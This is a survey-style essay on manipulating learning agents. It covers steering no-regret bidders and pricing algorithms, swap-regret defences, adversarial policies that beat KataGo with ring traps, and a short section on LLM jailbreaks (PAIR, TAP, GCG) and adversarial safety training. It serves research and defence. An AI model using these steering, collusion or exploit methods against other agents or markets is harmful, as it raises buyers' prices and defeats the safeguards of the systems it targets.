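- When it is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second. The total stays above zero until the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding.
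- When it is worth 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4. The total reaches zero after round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns 200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 over the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. Her revenue is 400 instead of 300. The buyer's surplus (the value of what it got minus what it paid) is 150, half what it would have been at a constant price of 1/4.

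The seller can earn more by giving the buyer more bids to choose from. Each bid is cheap at first and expensive later, and she times the changes so that the buyer moves on to another bid, buys in every round and ends up with almost no surplus. Braverman and colleagues proved that her revenue then approaches the full value of the item, 600 in this example, against any mean-based buyer. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so she doesn't need to know how often each value occurs.

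In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended the result to several mean-based bidders. Selling to several bidders is harder because the seller also has to find out who values the item most in each round. Their auction alternates between ordinary second-price rounds and rounds with heavy surcharges, and they call it "fairly impractical".

A buyer can block this scheme by never bidding more than the item is worth, because the scheme relies on luring it into such bids. But a seller can still exploit this buyer. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins at a price of 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins nothing for 400 rounds and after that wins at a price of 1/4. When the item is worth 1, the higher bid gains the buyer 1/2 a round from the start. The lower bid would gain 3/4 a round from round 401, but its total doesn't catch up until the final round, so the buyer keeps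 bidding 1/2 and pays double for 800 rounds. The seller earns 350 in all, still more than 300. This second scheme looks like an ordinary auction with a falling reserve price, so a buyer has less reason to suspect it.

Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying more than the item is worth isn't necessarily foolish, because without knowing the seller's plan it can't tell whether high prices are permanent or temporary. They give a learning rule that keeps the seller from earning more than she would with her best fixed price. The rule also compares the buyer's bids at each value with how it bid when the item was worth less. For example, a buyer who values the item at 1/2 would notice that it had already learned to stop bidding when the item was worth 1/4.

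It is less certain how exposed real bidders are. Braverman and colleagues cite a finding by Nekipelov and colleagues that bidding for advertisements on Bing was largely consistent with low regret. But exploitable and safe algorithms both produce low regret, so this finding does not show that those advertisers were mean-based.

### What the manipulator must compute and know

Deng and colleagues described the manipulator's task as a control problem. The learner's total payoff for each action is one coordinate of a point. Each of the manipulator's moves pushes the point in some direction, and the point's position determines what the learner plays. The manipulator wants the most profitable path, but Deng and colleagues left open how to find it.

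Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, showed that no fast general method exists for finding a near-optimal sequence of moves, even against plain multiplicative weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They translated a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance between cities is 1 or 2, into a game against such a learner. A near-optimal sequence of moves in that game would give a near-optimal tour, which is known to be hard to find. In the worst games, any fast method falls short of the best result by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

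This gives a learner little protection. The hard games have many actions, and the number grows with the length of play. Assos and colleagues list cases where others have found efficient strategies, including games with two actions per player, learners with a short memory, and several kinds of auctions and contracts. A manipulator can also do harm without finding the best path, since one switch from Top to Bottom was enough to earn 900.

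A bigger obstacle is that the manipulator may not know the learner's payoffs, which the learner has reason to hide or fake. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and includes an example of how much a wrong estimate can hurt the manipulator. She has a safe action that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 if the learner cooperates and −10 if it doesn't. The learner cooperates as long as she plays safe at least two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, she earns an average of 1/3 per round. If she wrongly believes the threshold is 0.7, she plays safe slightly too often and still earns 0.3. But if she believes it is 0.6, the learner stops cooperating and she averages −4.

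She could find the threshold by experimenting, but this would be slow. Mean-based learners adjust slowly, which makes them easy to exploit but also means that she has to play a new mixture long enough to outweigh everything she did before to see how they respond to it. Each test can therefore take several times as long as the last. Handina and colleagues cite a result by Brown and colleagues that against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds she needs even to approach her Stackelberg value grows exponentially with the number of her actions.

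An accurate simulator of the learner removes most of this burden, because she can run her experiments on the simulator. But it is hard to know whether to trust it, or any other prediction of the learner's behaviour. Handina and colleagues proved that no single strategy can guarantee, in every game and against every no-regret learner, that she comes close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and keeps her own regret low when it is bad. In some games, checking a prediction takes about as many rounds as doing without one. She can get both guarantees when each side has only two actions and the learner's regret stays low over shorter stretches of play as well as over the whole game. To check the prediction, she tries mixtures slightly on either side of the predicted threshold and sees whether the learner responds differently.

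Another simulation had park rangers try to steer elephant poachers, who were the learners. The rangers did better when they had accurate predictions of the poachers' payoffs, and fell back on a safer strategy when the predictions were wrong. So steering is not always hostile, and a defender who uses it faces the same limits as an attacker.

### Pricing algorithms

Online shops are an obvious place to look for steering, because sellers can see each other's prices and many use software to respond to them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a market where one seller uses a no-regret pricing algorithm and a second seller then optimises against it. In the paper's simplest model, the seller with the lower price gets the whole sale.

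A small example shows how this can raise prices. Suppose production costs nothing, prices are in whole cents, and buyers will pay up to $1. The second seller tosses a coin each round to decide whether to charge 50 cents or $1. The learner earns 49 cents a round if it charges 49 cents and sells every time, but an average of 49.5 cents if it charges 99 cents and sells half the time. It eventually settles on 99 cents, and the second seller averages 25 cents a round by selling at 50 cents half the time. Buyers pay 74.5 cents on average, though ordinary competition would have driven the price close to zero.

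The learner gains from being steered here while buyers pay higher prices, so by Manheim's definition the learner hasn't suffered a failure. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a similar outcome follows for every no-regret learner, including those with low swap regret, as long as the second seller does at least as well as random pricing would. The second seller doesn't need to threaten the learner or react to its prices. The guaranteed share of the monopoly price is small in their proofs but about 74% or more in their numerical results. If both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms instead, prices in the simple model fall to the competitive level.

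A seller can also influence a rival by choosing how fast its own algorithm learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where two firms earn 8 each if both set a high price and −1 each if both set a low one. If only one firm sets a low price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Cutting its price gains a firm 1 if the rival's price is high (9 instead of 8) and 2 if the rival's price is already low (−1 instead of −3). A firm that cuts its price quickly therefore gives its rival's algorithm a stronger incentive to do the same.

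Both algorithms always end up at the low price, but the firms care about their profits along the way. If both start out charging the high price 90% of the time and one firm's learning rate is 1, the other does best with a rate of about 0.91. The effect is small here and depends on the payoffs. If switching to the low price gains more when the rival's price is high than when it is low, faster learning is always better.

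*Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) tests an attack on three pricing algorithms from the economics literature in simulated markets with two sellers. The targets, designed by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and colleagues, all used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit of each price in each market situation. Each target first trained against a copy of itself. The attacker then changed its own prices, recorded how the target responded, and worked out which repeating sequence of prices would earn the attacker the most. Recording the responses took at most 1,753 rounds.

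| Target | Profits against a copy (target, copy) | Profits under attack (target, attacker) | Profits when the attacker maximises the joint total (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 |

The attacker always ended up much better off, but the harm to the target varied. Klein's algorithm lost all its profit, the one by Calvano and colleagues lost less than a fifth, and the one by Tesauro and Kephart had almost no profit to lose. The markets also differed in how buyers responded to prices, so these figures can't be used to rank the algorithms by how easy they are to exploit.

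The targets had stopped learning before the attack began, so the attacker exploited their fixed reactions. It did not build up the misleading totals used in Deng and colleagues' game, so the experiment supports the theory only indirectly. When Rocher and colleagues let the targets retrain after each attack, the targets could win back some profit, but repeated rounds of attack and retraining tended to reduce both sides' profits. Against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm, both sellers eventually earned almost nothing.

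An owner whose profits suddenly collapse is also likely to switch the algorithm off. Rocher and colleagues therefore tested an attacker that steers towards high profits for both sellers, which gives the target's owner little reason to step in. In an illustration based on hotel rooms that cost €50 to provide, the attack raised the price from €50 to €83.

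## Learning rules that cannot be steered

The learner in Deng and colleagues' game finished with zero regret, but looking separately at the 450 rounds when it played Right shows that it would have done better playing Mid in them.

### Swap regret

Take a rule π that names a replacement for each of the learner's actions (possibly the action itself). Swap regret is what the learner would have gained by following the best such rule:

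Swap regret = max_π Σ u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for ordinary regret. The table splits the 1,000-round example by what the learner played.

| Rounds | Learner's action | Payoff | Payoff with Left | Payoff with Mid | Payoff with Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–550 | Left | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Right | 0 | −450 | 450 | 0 |

The best rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Mid. It would have earned the learner 450, so the learner's swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round. Swap regret is never lower than ordinary regret, because replacing every action with a single one, such as Mid, is also a rule. A no-swap-regret algorithm ensures that swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

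### Why low swap regret stops steering

A learner is non-manipulable if, in the long run, its opponent can do no better by changing her strategy over time than by committing to one mixed strategy and repeating it. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) requires this to hold whatever the opponent's payoffs are, so the learner does not need to know them.

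Deng and colleagues proved that such a learner limits a manipulator to her Stackelberg value. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the Right rounds, the manipulator played some mixture of Top and Bottom. If another column would have done clearly better against that mixture, the learner could have gained by swapping Right for it, so low swap regret means that Right was close to a best response. The manipulator therefore earned about what she would have earned by committing to that mixture and letting the learner answer with Right, which is at most her Stackelberg value. The same is true of the Left and Mid rounds, and so of the average over all rounds.

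In this game, her Stackelberg value is 0, so however she orders her moves, she can't get a lasting average above 0.

Low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee that a learner cannot be steered. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that if an algorithm can be made to incur swap regret of R, there is a game in which a manipulator earns R/2 more than her Stackelberg value in total. They constructed this game for the proof, and it gives the manipulator 2^N actions if the learner has N. A learner with high swap regret may therefore be safe in the games it actually plays, but this is not guaranteed.

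### Building such a learner from ordinary ones

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains the method as a form of delegation. The learner runs one copy of the original algorithm for each of its actions. The copy for Left handles the rounds in which the learner plays Left, and recommends what to play in them.

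The difficulty is that a copy may recommend an action other than its own. Suppose the copy for Left recommends Left 80% of the time, and the copy for Right recommends Left 40% of the time. The learner looks for action probabilities that stay the same when it picks a copy with those probabilities and follows its recommendation. Here they are 2/3 for Left and 1/3 for Right, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. The learner plays Left with probability 2/3, then divides each action's payoff between the copies in the same proportions. If the payoff from Left would have been 3 in that round, the copy for Left records 2 and the copy for Right records 1.

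Each copy has low regret on its own share of the payoffs, so replacing Left with another action wherever it appeared would have gained little, and the same is true for Right. Adding up these small gains gives low swap regret.

A simplified version, in which each copy recommends the action with the highest total in its own records, shows why the trick with Top and Bottom fails. The copy for Left stops recommending Left after round 550, when the ordinary learner also stopped playing it, and the learner tries Right. But the copy for Right has no records from the first half. After one round against Bottom, its totals are −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so it recommends Mid, and the learner plays Mid for the remaining 449 rounds. The manipulator gets −896 instead of 900. A proper version uses randomised copies and shifts more gradually.

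### Incomplete models and exploitability

A no-swap-regret learner has no model of its opponent's moves or goals and works only from its own payoffs. Yet even an opponent who knows its algorithm exactly gains nothing lasting from varying her play. So Manheim's step from "incomplete" to "exploitable" does not hold in general. The column player who tossed a coin was already a counterexample, but he was safe because he ignored everything the row player did, whereas a no-swap-regret learner adapts to its opponent and still can't be steered.

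Some of Manheim's argument still holds. The learner needs a complete list of its own actions. The guarantee covers only moves inside the game, and it limits what the manipulator gains, whereas Manheim defines a failure by what the victim loses. The column player in Conitzer's game already had low swap regret but still ended up with about 0.5 instead of 1.

A different measure of regret might help with that loss. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes Repeated Policy Regret, which also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played differently. It counts the column player's loss if the row player would have gone back to U against someone who stuck to L. In experiments where all players minimised this regret, they could reach more cooperative outcomes in games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best together but each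 is tempted by a safe catch alone. A learner can keep this regret low only under restrictions, including limits on how much of the past the players' strategies can depend on.

### How long the protection takes

The cap holds in the long run, which can be very long. In one of Hartline's examples, the manipulator earns 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner earns 0.01 if she plays Up and it plays Right, and all other payoffs are 0. Her Stackelberg value is 0, because a best-responding learner plays Right whenever she might play Up. But if she always plays Up, a learner that plays Left half the time has a swap regret of only 0.005 a round, and she earns 0.5 a round.

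To hold her to 0.1, the learner has to reduce its swap regret to 0.001 a round. If its algorithm allows for payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound for two actions guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would wait about 15,000 years for that guarantee. The learner is slow to correct its mistake because it loses almost nothing by it.

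Reducing swap regret takes even longer when the learner has more actions. By Hartline's bounds, an ordinary learner with 1,000 actions gets its average regret down to 0.01 after about 276,000 rounds, while a Blum-Mansour learner needs 276 million to get its average swap regret that low. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes newer methods that scale much better with the number of actions, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the target gets stricter. They therefore suit a learner that has many actions and can accept a rough guarantee.

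The basic version also assumes that the learner can work out what each of its other actions would have earned, but a shop often knows only what it sold at the price it charged. In a standard remedy that Hartline describes, the learner tries every action occasionally and scales up the payoffs it observes. If the learner earns 3 from an action it plays 10% of the time, it records 30 for that action and 0 for the rest, which is right on average. This takes still more rounds. Either way, the guarantee assumes that the payoffs are genuine, so it does not cover a manipulator who can falsify them.

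### Private information and games with several moves

In a Bayesian game, a player has private information, called a type, such as how much an item is worth to a buyer today. Mansour and colleagues showed that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not protect the player from manipulation.

A small example shows what goes wrong. In each round, the manipulator plays X or Y, and the learner is equally likely to be type A or type B. The learner can either guess which one the manipulator played or play safe. It gets a payoff of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, while playing safe gives type A 0.8 and type B 0.6. The manipulator gets 1 if type A guesses or type B plays safe, and 0 otherwise.

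If she commits to a mixture, type A guesses only when one of her moves has a probability of at least 0.8, and type B would then guess too. She can never get what she wants from both types, so her Stackelberg value is 0.5. If she instead alternates between 100 rounds of X and 100 rounds of Y, type A's algorithm may learn the pattern and guess correctly, while type B's settles on playing safe. Neither type then has any swap regret, because type A earns 1 every time and type B would average only 0.5 by always making the same guess. She earns 1 in every round, twice her Stackelberg value.

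The learner can detect the problem by treating its whole plan as one action. During the X rounds, its plan is "guess X as type A, play safe as type B". Replacing that plan with "guess X as either type" would have earned type B an extra 0.4 each time. Mansour and colleagues defined a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, based on swaps between whole plans, and proved that a learner that keeps it low holds the manipulator to her Stackelberg value. But their algorithm's running time grows with the number of plans, which increases quickly and reaches a million with ten actions and six types.

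The same problem arises in extensive-form games, such as poker or bargaining, where players move several times and a plan has to cover every situation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a measure that works for both kinds of game. An algorithm that can see its opponent's moves is non-manipulable if and only if it keeps profile swap regret low, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for doing this. However, calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. An auditor may therefore be better off inspecting the algorithm than its results.

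### Several learners at once

All these guarantees concern one learner facing one manipulator. An online marketplace has many sellers, and its owner may be steering them. Collina and colleagues showed that several no-swap-regret learners can be manipulated jointly even though each is protected on its own.

In their example, two learners each try to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and she earns 1 when their choices differ. If she alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, each Blum-Mansour learner stays close to 50–50, and because they randomise independently, they disagree about half the time. If she instead chooses at random with fixed probabilities, even by tossing a fair coin, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both learners towards the same choice and they disagree less often. Collina and colleagues prove a gain from alternating of only about 0.00001 a round, but a rough calculation for the fair coin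 suggests the real gain is nearer 0.015. The learners do no worse against the alternating sequence than against the coin. The example shows that guarantees against manipulation for each learner alone don't ensure that the learners are protected as a group, but it gives little indication of how much damage a marketplace owner could do.

Learners who shared a secret source of randomness could act as a single player and use the two-player result. Competing sellers may not trust each other enough for that, and regulators restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that randomise separately and are still jointly non-manipulable. In every round, each learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and plays its own part of that equilibrium. If one learner departs from the scheme in a way that harms the others, they can detect this from their own payoffs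 and switch to the Blum-Mansour method, so each keeps its individual protection.

Computing Nash equilibria is hard in general, and Collina and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithms can give joint protection in every game unless equilibria can also be found efficiently. Their proof uses a manipulator whose payoff is whatever one of the learners could have gained by changing its action. She earns nothing only if the learners are already at an equilibrium, so learners that always kept her payoff at zero would be computing equilibria.

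The joint scheme also requires the learners to know each other's payoffs, though not the manipulator's, whereas a single learner needs no model of any other agent. Manheim would say that learners in a group rarely have this much information about each other.

### Repeated auctions

Auctions have enough structure to avoid these difficulties. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) showed that even multiplicative weights, which sellers can otherwise exploit badly, becomes safe if the bidder changes what it learns.

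The exploitable buyer kept separate totals for each value the item could have. Zhao's bidder instead chooses what share of its values gets each bid, and never bids less for a higher value. For example, it might bid 0 for the lowest 30% of its values, 1/4 for the next 40% and 1/2 for the top 30%. After each round, it calculates how a small change in each share would have affected its expected profit, and gives those figures to any no-regret algorithm.

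If all bidders do this, the seller's long-run average revenue is at most that of Myerson's auction, which earns the most of any fixed truthful auction (one in which honest bidding is optimal). With a single buyer, Myerson's auction earns as much as the best fixed price. That was 300 in the earlier example, where changing the rules halfway earned the seller 400. Zhao proved that the seller's revenue beyond that of a truthful auction cannot exceed the algorithms' combined regret. The seller may change the format in every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing.

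*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) independently reached a similar result for a single buyer in first-price auctions, now the dominant format in online advertising. These results limit only the seller's revenue, so they don't protect bidders against a seller with another aim, such as favouring one of them.

### Language-model agents

Tests on language models have measured ordinary regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models make repeated decisions and play repeated games, telling them after each round what every action would have earned. Regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4's did not in some simple cases. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 18 agents choosing routes over 40 rounds with two standard no-regret algorithms. When past results were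 presented in the most helpful way, the agents did about as well as the algorithms in one game and came closer to equilibrium in the other. Neither experiment included a manipulator, and apparently no published study has tested language-model agents for swap regret or non-manipulability.

Even models with low ordinary regret may be steerable. Park and colleagues suggest, under assumptions about the human decisions in the training data, that the models behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total payoff so far and picks the action with the highest result. That algorithm is mean-based, so if the explanation is right, the models that scored well could be steered just as Deng and colleagues' learner was. The models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

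Developers could train for the stronger property directly. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, used swap regret as the quantity to minimize in training. They proved that for a very small model, with one layer of the attention mechanism that language models use, the Blum-Mansour method is a stationary point, where the training signal no longer changes the parameters. Training can have other stationary points, so the proof does not guarantee that even this small model would learn the Blum-Mansour method.

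## Searching for the blind spots of a trained agent

Nobody can profitably steer a learner with low swap regret, because it keeps adjusting to its opponent. Many agents stop adjusting when their developers release them, and then repeat their remaining mistakes. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to beat one such fixed agent using legal moves, and it may play badly against everyone else. This attack differs from steering because the target no longer learns, and from input spoofing because everything the target observes is true. A Go program that loses this way receives the correct board position but misjudges its value.

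### Why self-play seemed to be enough

AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned by playing against copies of itself, as did the Go programs modelled on it. One argument for their safety is that self-play approaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in such a game, because it secures the maximin payoff against anyone. By this argument, a program that became superhuman through self-play should have almost nothing left to exploit.

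The first premise fails because the proofs cover idealised self-play, for example an agent that always finds the best reply to the average of all its earlier play. An agent that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each version loses every game to the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found such a loop involving KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The paper's adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This counts against the argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that such loops fade as skill rises in games like Go.

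Self-play also corrects mistakes only in positions that come up. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that two copies of it reach once in 100,000 games. Fixing the mistake would change at most one result in 100,000, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent that can create the position in nine games out of ten will win those nine. Beating strong humans doesn't reveal the problem either, as long as the humans aren't aiming for that position.

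An agent's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent can earn against it. If a win counts as 1 and the players swap colours between games, the value of Go is 0.5, because two perfect players would average 0.5 each. If an adversary wins 97% of its games against an agent, that agent's exploitability is at least 0.47. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game with about 10^172 positions, and a failed search for an adversary doesn't prove that none exists.

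### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues first circulated their results in 2022. They assumed grey-box access, meaning they could feed KataGo's neural network any position and read its output but could not see its parameters. The output consists of likely moves and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead from the promising moves, and its number of visits is roughly the number of continuations it examines before playing.

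The adversary had a design similar to KataGo's and started from random parameters. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead and came to KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full-strength KataGo, which would make it hard to learn anything, so training began against early, weak versions and moved on to later ones, then to versions that searched further.

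The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo was using, its largest territory didn't count while stray enemy stones remained inside. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A second adversary, trained against the patched version, found a deeper flaw.

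In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the enemy can't fill both at once. The second adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, while the adversary surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until the adversary fills the last point and captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often it detects the danger only one move before the capture. Beginners can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

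With 4,096 visits a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. More search helped, but it was impractically slow. With ten million visits a move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Other Go programs share the flaw. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win none of these games. People do better because they can adapt. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the study, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. Pelrine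 also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

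Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained the defender against the latest adversary, mixing those games with ordinary self-play, and then trained the adversary against the new defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misreads a large ring. They trained the transformer to play at the level of top humans.

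| Defence | How the new adversary won | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | A ring around a very small group (the race's last adversary) | 65,536 | 42% |
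| Nine-round arms race | A long ring (an adversary from outside the race) | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | A ring with small groups inside, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences failed because they taught the program to handle particular rings. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer listed some of the ways rings differ: their size, whether they have an eye, whether the group inside can survive, and whether there is another ring within the ring. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Each adversary settles on one or two kinds that work, so a defender that trains against it learns to handle those but stays weak against many others. The arms race made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but its last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing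 power used to train the defender, still won often, even against deep search.

The two-stone gift is a separate blind spot. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule changed. The rule makes no difference in nearly all ordinary games, so the training data contained barely any examples where it mattered. Extra search fixes this mistake more easily than the blind spot for rings, because the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

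Tseng and colleagues concluded from the transformer's losses that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was the most likely remaining explanation. A 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original adversary in 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and in 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Since both networks were vulnerable without self-play, a shortage of rings in the training games, whoever played them, is a better explanation for both studies' results.

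The drop from 70% to 24% is limited evidence of robustness, because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the original adversary won no games against a defended KataGo, but it won 92% after further training that used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

The KataGo project released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. They are stronger than all its earlier networks, but the project measures strength in games between its own networks, and that kind of test missed the rings before. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". A large enough ring with the right combination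 of features can still fool the network. KataGo is therefore robust to the attacks its developers know about, but there is little reason to think it would withstand a determined search for a new one.

Training an agent against a varied population of opponents and aiming directly at an equilibrium both look more promising in theory. Researchers have used equilibrium methods to beat professionals at poker and to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. These methods address the premise that failed, though at Go's scale an approximate equilibrium could have blind spots too.

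### Beyond two-player games

The second premise of the self-play argument also fails with more than two players. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy for all three, and each averages 0. But if two of them agree always to choose the same number, the third, still tossing a coin, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. An agent that has learned a perfect equilibrium strategy can therefore still be exploited. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to systems with several parties, with attacks that work through neutral agents.

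Defenders in any game need a way to find many different weaknesses without much computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a team of trained agents fails and keeps a varied collection of them. It searches over situations directly instead of training an opponent, which makes it much faster than an attack like the one on KataGo. A situation found this way shows that the agent has a weakness, but an opponent would still have to bring that situation about to exploit it.

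A defence can also look good because the attacks on it were poorly tuned. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows this for spoofing, where attackers distort what an agent observes, but the lesson also applies to other kinds of manipulation. The study tested six defences against 432 variants of one attack, and the variants that worked best against one defence often failed against another. Earlier studies had tried as few as 30 variants.

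For language models, the closest equivalent of an unusual but legal move is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes an attacker model and a defender model that train against each other, much as in the arms race in Go. The table shows the success rates of three established attacks, each adapted to the model it targeted.

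| Attack | Original model | After training against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The training focused mainly on readable prompts, which PAIR and TAP write but GCG doesn't, and the defence worked less well against GCG. As in Go, the defence protected best against attacks that resembled the training examples. The Go results also suggest that an attacker model trained from scratch against the finished defender would do better than PAIR, TAP or GCG.

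### Limiting access to the target

An obvious objection is that these attacks need far more contact with the target than a manipulator would normally get. For each of its moves, the adversary examined about 600 continuations, querying KataGo's network for its replies, over more than 2,000 days of processor time. A company that lets outsiders play only ordinary games at ordinary speed rules this method out, and it would also see an attacker practising.

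That works only if the attacker can't practise on something similar. Anyone can download KataGo, and the ring that beat it also beat FineArt, which nobody outside its company can inspect. A person needs only some game records and an explanation to learn the attack. Attackers can quickly work out simpler targets, such as the pricing algorithms that Rocher and colleagues attacked. A low success rate may also be enough if the attacker can keep trying. The adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games, and at that rate twelve attempts would give a better-than-even chance of at least one win.

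Restricting access to an agent also keeps out people who would report the weaknesses they find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but apparently none of them had exploited the ring before Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses. Wang's team gave its game records to Wu, who used them to train KataGo. An owner who restricts access has to fund that kind of search internally.

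Limiting an attacker's access to the target is more useful if the target can adapt. A frozen program that loses to a trick will keep losing to it, so its regret grows with every game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while attackers are still probing it. An attacker who gets only a few games before each update has much less time to find and exploit a flaw. But if the target learns from its opponents, they can again steer what it learns, and so can anyone able to feed it false games.

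## False evidence (input spoofing)

Input spoofing means giving a learner false evidence. In Manheim's model, the victim learns which actions have the highest payoffs from public data about the state of the world, and the opponent adds invented events to that data. Low swap regret protects a learner from steering but not from input spoofing.

### Real trades and cancelled orders

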